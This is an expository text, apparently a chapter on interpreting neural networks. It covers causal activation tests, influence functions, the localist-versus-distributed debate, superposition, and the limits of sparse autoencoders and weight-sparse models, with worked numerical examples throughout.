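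Similar tests work on activation patterns inside a network, where the suspected basis may be a reasoning step the model never wrote down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found activity that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original answer rested on an intermediate step about the state, and not just on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. An evidentialist would also consider this the right kind of basis, because Dallas being in Texas supports the answer.

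### Tracing an answer to its training

A causal test on the input or the activations shows what an answer depends on now, but finding out how the network came to treat snow as a sign of wolves requires going back to the training data. The most direct method is to remove a training example, retrain the network and compare the answers.

The simplified version of Network A, which connects the animal and property codes directly to one output, shows what this can turn up. Suppose all its weights start at 0. In one round of training, each true statement raises the weights of its active input units by 0.01, and each false statement lowers them by 0.01. The network never sees "Cats have legs", but each statement still changes the output for it by 0.01 for every active unit the two have in common:

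| Training statement | Active units shared with "Cats have legs" | Contribution to the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats have fleas | 8 | +0.08 |
| Dogs have legs | 6 | +0.06 |
| Cats have fur | 6 | +0.06 |
| Fish have gills | 2 | +0.02 |
| Fish have legs (false) | 6 | −0.06 |

With all 16 statements, the network's output for "Cats have legs" is 0.20. Without "Cats have fleas" it would be 0.12, and without "Dogs have legs" it would be 0.14. So the correct leaning depends more on the statement about fleas than on the one about dogs. This is because the codes for "fleas" and "legs" happen to overlap, which doesn't reflect any fact about animals. A person who inferred that cats have legs because they have fleas would reach the right conclusion for a poor reason.

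In longer training the contributions no longer add up, because each correction depends on the ones before it. Retraining a large model for every example would also take far too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the network, using a statistical technique called influence functions. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts were more often related to the question by theme than by shared wording. This is mildly reassuring about the basis of the answers, but the estimates are rough and influence was usually spread over many texts.

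Epistemologists disagree about how much a belief's history matters to its justification. Most people know that whales are mammals but have forgotten where they learned it. If only present evidence counts, their justification has to come from something they still have, such as a confident memory. For a reliabilist like Goldman, the origin also counts, so a belief picked up from a joke and remembered as fact would be unjustified, however confident the memory. A network's weights normally don't record which text a fact came from, so an evaluator needs the training data to apply the historical standard. The developers of most leading language models don't publish that data.

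## Turning distributed codes into one-unit-per-concept codes

Changing the snow in a picture exposes the wolf classifier's reliance on it only if somebody has already thought to test snow. If the classifier had a unit labelled "snow", an evaluator could find it among the active units and then test it. ECHO has labelled units because a person builds each network by hand, but nobody could build an image classifier or a language model that way. An evaluator who wants labels for such a network has to either recode its patterns after training or have it trained so that its units are readable from the start.

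### Choosing what units mean or letting training decide

Psychologists argued about a similar choice long before language models. Page (2000) made the case for localist models in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, which he called a "localist manifesto", at a time when fully distributed networks dominated the field. By his definition, a model of word recognition is localist if every word in its vocabulary has at least one unit that responds most strongly to that word. The layers that feed into those units can still be distributed to any degree.

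Localist models are easier to interpret. Goldsmith (1998) observed that their parts correspond fairly transparently to a theory's claims about the mind, which isn't true of distributed models. According to Page's reply to his critics, *Sticking to the manifesto*, localist models are also insensitive to the interference that can make distributed networks forget.

Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, objected that a modeller who is free to decide what the units mean can fit almost any result. For example, with three extra assumptions Page could explain why the age at which people learned a word affects how they process it, but a localist model without those assumptions might have explained the absence of any effect equally well. Plaut and McClelland preferred to let training find a code and then check whether the network behaved as people do. They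 also doubted that a network could learn one unit per word without awkward decisions about what counts as the same word. A misspelling such as "Antartica", for instance, presumably doesn't need a new unit.

This objection has some force against a theory of the mind. It matters less to an engineer who only wants a readable network, but the engineer faces a related risk that the concepts listed in advance are not the ones the task requires.

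Training sometimes produces selective units that nobody designed. Plaut and McClelland noted that networks tend to learn dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words aloud, but much sparser patterns with less overlap when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces. Bowers and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks learn highly selective units because such units overcome what the researchers called the superposition catastrophe, in which several items that are active together blend into an ambiguous pattern, as happened in the locked-house network. They trained networks to hold several words at once, which penalises such blends, and found units for single letters and words.

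### Measuring whether a unit is selective

Researchers disagree about how to tell that a unit stands for something. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 cells in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys that were looking at faces. The number of faces that the researchers could identify from the cells' activity grew exponentially with the number of cells, roughly as

number of faces = 3 × 2^(0.4 × number of cells)

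at 50 percent accuracy. That gives 12 faces for five cells and 48 for ten. They reasoned that if each cell stood for one face, the number should grow only in proportion to the number of cells, and concluded that the code was "truly distributed".

Page (2017) argued in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* that this doesn't follow. Suppose a cell represents his great-aunt. It will respond fairly strongly to his grandmother, who looked like her, and weakly to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The cell's activity therefore helps distinguish two people it doesn't represent, and a few more such cells will distinguish many more. He simulated a localist network using 110 faces, each coded as 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern that Abbott and colleagues had found in the monkeys. So we can't determine what a unit represents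 from the information in its activity.

Other measures use one unit's responses directly, but their results can also conflict. Suppose a unit has activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for three sentences about Paris, and 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 for four sentences about other things.

| Measure | Result | Is it a "Paris" unit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest response | 0.9, to a sentence about Paris | yes |
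| Average response | 0.67 for Paris, 0.125 for the rest | yes, to a large extent |
| Complete separation | One Paris sentence (0.3) scores below another sentence (0.4) | no |

Complete separation is the strictest of these criteria. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) counts a unit as localist when its activations for one class are clearly separated from its activations for everything else, because the unit's activation then shows whether that class is present. An evaluator who wants to read concepts off single units needs nearly this much separation.

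When separation is incomplete, it is more informative to report two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of a unit's active cases in which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's cases in which the unit is active. If we count activations above 0.5 as active, the "Paris" unit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

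Here it is 0.8. A high F1 score can still hide the fact that all of a unit's errors are omissions.

### Why learned codes overlap

In large networks, many units fail even the lenient tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, computer code and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small networks. On this account, each concept has a direction in the space of activation patterns, and the directions overlap when the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

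A network with two units can represent three concepts by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. For example, Paris could be (1, 0), bicycle (−0.5, 0.87) and banana (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are active, the network's activity is the sum of their directions. We read off a concept by projecting that activity onto the concept's direction, as a probe does.

| Active concepts | Pattern | Reading for Paris | Reading for bicycle | Reading for banana |
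| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris and bicycle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore negative readings, a single active concept gives a clear reading, and two active concepts each give a reading at half strength. Three active concepts cancel out, leaving the same pattern as when none is active. The code therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 3 cases out of 10,000. If each is instead active half the time, this happens in half of all cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* infers that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

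A distributed code doesn't have to involve superposition. If two concepts have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each uses both units, but the directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own unit. No rotation could do this for the locked house, whose four patterns occupy only three dimensions because two pairs have the same sum.

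Superposition is still a working hypothesis about large networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that mixed units also arise in networks with spare capacity, and lists rotated axes and redundancy caused by training noise as competing explanations. A successful probe is evidence that a concept has a direction, but not that the direction overlaps with others. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

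### Recoding a trained network

If concepts do have overlapping directions and few are active at once, it should be possible to recover them. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting each activation pattern with a much larger set of units, few of which are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. For an activation pattern x, it computes

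z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z contains the activations of the new units. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and f sets low values to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one new unit, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those directions. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following as small as possible on average:

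loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the activations in z

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the highest activations instead of penalising activity.

In the example with three concepts, suppose the columns of W_dec are the three directions, W_enc contains the same numbers, both constants are 0, and f sets negative values to 0. The pattern for Paris then gives z = (1, 0, 0), and the autoencoder rebuilds the pattern exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. Paris and bicycle together give z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt pattern is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be. The squared distance is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. The autoencoder turns the two mixed units into three readable ones, but with some error when concepts occur together.

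Nobody decides in advance what the new units mean, so this is discovery in Plaut and McClelland's sense. Researchers have to label the units afterwards, and there may be tens of thousands of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers typically collect texts that activate a unit and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then test the description by asking a model to predict from it which texts or words activate the unit. The better the predictions, the higher the unit's interpretability score. Researchers also check whether single units match known concepts and whether changing a unit affects the network as its label suggests.

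The method's main advantage is that it leaves the original network and its abilities unchanged. Researchers have applied it to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and early work on small models found units for DNA sequences and legal terms. The method can also reveal things that nobody was looking for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset for telling human writing from text generated by ChatGPT. One unit separated the two quite well, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well on this dataset just by using the last character. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over millions of words of other text and looking at where it was most active.

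Recoding makes a representation larger and less accurate. Korznikov and colleagues recoded patterns from the language model Gemma 2 2B using 73,728 units, 32 times the number of dimensions in the original patterns. A fully trained version captured about 85 percent of the variation in the patterns. The remaining 15 percent is missing from the recoded version but still affects the original network, so a judgment about the recoded version may not hold for the network.

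### Building readable units in

A concept bottleneck gives a network readable units during training. In this design, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, one layer has a unit for each concept on a list, and the final answer depends only on those units. A network that identifies birds, for example, might first predict wing colour and beak shape and then predict the species from them. An evaluator can correct the wing colour and see whether the predicted species changes.

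The trainer has to choose the concepts and label examples of each, so this is Page's approach applied to engineering, and something like Plaut and McClelland's objection applies again. If the list of concepts leaves out a feature that distinguishes two species, the network may confuse them. Training may also encode the missing information in the exact value of the "wing colour" unit, and then the unit's label no longer describes everything the next layer gets from it.

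Another approach restricts the connections between units without specifying what each unit should represent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with few connections can't easily share a concept with many other units.

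The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The part that closed quotations had 12 components and nine connections. One of its units detected opening quotation marks, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Disabling everything outside such a part left performance on its task intact, while disabling the part itself severely damaged performance.

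Another task shows what knowing a model's mechanism can add to a reliability score. The model had to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that it averaged an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treated a high average as a sign of a nested list. They therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A test on short lists would have given the model a high score without revealing this weakness.

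*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a much larger share than in ordinary models. An evaluator could then read some of the stored information from the weights, without running an input through the network.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They could not yet keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in these small models, concepts in the harder tasks were often spread over several units that also had other functions.

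Researchers have also tried to get some of the benefit of sparsity for an ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with extra layers that translate between their activation patterns. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a readable sparse copy could help researchers study a network too large to rebuild.

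### Different units from different training runs

If sparse autoencoders found the concepts that a network uses, training one twice should give the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They matched units across runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and counted units as shared if their similarity was at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of units were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 units on the model Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of a run's units had no counterpart in any other run.

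Some of the unmatched units were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. This makes the result more troubling for an evaluator, because a list of readable units from one run can omit many that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the units usefully divide up the patterns but aren't a complete list of what the network uses.

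A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most units reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable units harmed both the rebuilt patterns and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable units tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

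The two studies used different models, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agree less, so the rise from 30 to 75 percent doesn't measure progress. Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for the disagreement, which is that the unstable units of different runs occupy much the same region of the space of patterns but divide it differently. In the two-dimensional example, one run might produce three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might produce the same three turned by 60 degrees. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no units would match, even though both sets span the same plane. An evaluator could trust that something in this plane matters without trusting either set of labels.

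### Readable units in random networks

High interpretability scores don't show that a unit reflects anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In many cases, especially with the larger models, units from the random versions scored about as well. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where each word's input code changed randomly every time the word appeared.

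A plausible explanation is that even a random network passes on information about which words it received. A unit in such a network can be accurately labeled as responding to the word "lion", even though training did not produce that response. Units in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas units in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. An evaluator can therefore learn something from the kind of unit, but should also train an autoencoder on a randomized copy of the network for comparison.

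Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known concepts. They generated artificial 100-dimensional patterns, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers expect in real networks, four types of autoencoder all captured 71 percent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real networks are similar, a readable code is most likely to omit rare concepts, and good overall accuracy would not reveal the omission.

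They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the weights at or near random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the rebuilt patterns | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single units to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

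One "partly random" variant kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Its success shows that the usual scores can't distinguish well-placed units from roughly placed ones. It doesn't show that the units are arbitrary, because a unit can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it has learned.

### Labels that miss cases

Suppose a network has one direction for "capital city" and another, at right angles to it, for "Paris". Paris is a capital, so a sentence about Paris activates both. An autoencoder with a unit for each concept would have two activations of 1 and a penalty of 2λ. It could rebuild the pattern equally well with a single "Paris" unit whose direction lies halfway between the two. That unit's activation would be about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "capital city"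 unit that responds to Madrid and Rome but not to Paris.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one concept implies another. They found an example in a unit of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't respond to the word "short", but a separate unit for "short" did, and that unit carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the first-letter part of the "short" unit's direction, switching that unit off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling.

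They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in those with more units or fewer active at once. The gaps are hard to notice because people usually inspect the texts that activate a unit most. In an illustration from *SAEBench* (2025), a "starts with S" unit might respond to 95 percent of the words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5 percent, and looking at its strongest responses would not reveal that it had missed any.

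A label can also be too broad. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a unit described as "mentions of living rooms". It picked out English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, and the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Some labels are simply wrong. One unit that responded to Italian subjects, with an AUROC of 0.989, had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

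### Small gains over simple probes

If recoded units correspond closely to a network's concepts, they should make a concept easier to detect, particularly when there are few examples to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They trained probes on both the recoded units and the original patterns. The probes on recoded units did better on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. Adding these probes to the available methods brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common. They also did worse than a standard probe when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test sentences differed from the training sentences.

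An earlier study reported a small advantage for recoded units. When Kantamneni and colleagues used information from every word in a text, as that study had, the recoded units at first outperformed an ordinary probe on 19.6 percent of the datasets. This fell to 8.7 percent when they used a better ordinary probe.

These results suggest that an evaluator who already knows which concept to look for should usually start with an ordinary probe. They are less informative about finding concepts nobody has thought of, because every question in the test had labels. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of a network's concepts might help probes only slightly.

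### From concepts to claims

Even a sparse autoencoder with perfect labels would not give the evaluator a list of beliefs. A unit for "Paris" or "capital city" stands for a concept, which isn't true or false, whereas each unit in ECHO stands for a whole claim. *An extended local connectionist manifesto* (2000) makes a similar criticism of Page's localist manifesto, that its model doesn't deal with complex items such as events, situations and plans.

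To see why the gap matters, consider these sentences:

| Sentence | Active units | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy. | Paris, Rome, France, Italy, capital city | two true |
| Paris is the capital of Italy and Rome is the capital of France. | Paris, Rome, France, Italy, capital city | two false |

The same units are active in each case, so the evaluator can't tell from them which sentence the network has read, let alone whether the network accepts it. This is the locked house problem again, except that the units now stand for readable concepts. Language models partly avoid it because they produce a separate pattern for each word, so the "France" unit may be active at a different word from the "Italy" unit. The network may also have more specific units, such as one for the capital of France. But "Paris is the capital of France",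 "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Paris is not the capital of France" can all activate that unit.

Giving each claim its own unit would solve this problem, but there are too many claims. With 10,000 things and 100 relations between them, there are 10 billion possible claims of the form "A stands in this relation to B". ECHO can use one unit per claim because each of its networks covers only one dispute. A network that covers every subject has to build claims out of reusable parts.

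An evaluator might be able to read some claims from the connections between concept units. If activity in the units for "France" and "capital city" regularly activates the unit for "Paris", the weights between them contain something like the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which the evaluator can write down as a sentence and check. A network with very few nonzero weights might have only a handful of connections to inspect. But the same connections could reflect only how often people mention Paris after "the capital of France", so the evaluator still needs the tests for belief to decide between these interpretations.

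A concept unit can be accurate in a limited sense. If a "snow" unit is active for pictures without snow, the network misrepresents those pictures, and the evaluator can measure such errors with precision and recall.

Readable units also help an evaluator assess reliability, because they suggest ways to group the cases. In the wildlife-camera example, the evaluator had to think of comparing day and night. A unit for darkness that was active in most of the wrong answers would have suggested that comparison. But with 73,728 units to choose from, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 740 irrelevant ones, so the evaluator should confirm any promising grouping on new cases before reporting separate reliability figures.

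The units provide candidates for causal tests of what an answer is based on. If changing a unit changes the answer, that is good evidence that the answer depends on it, even if the unit might have been labeled differently in other runs. A test that leaves the answer unchanged is weaker evidence that the concept plays no part, because absorption may have moved some of the concept to another unit. For example, switching off a "snow" unit would not remove snow from the representation of a picture if a "snowy pine trees" unit had absorbed it. Even a clear result does not show whether snow is a good reason for the answer.
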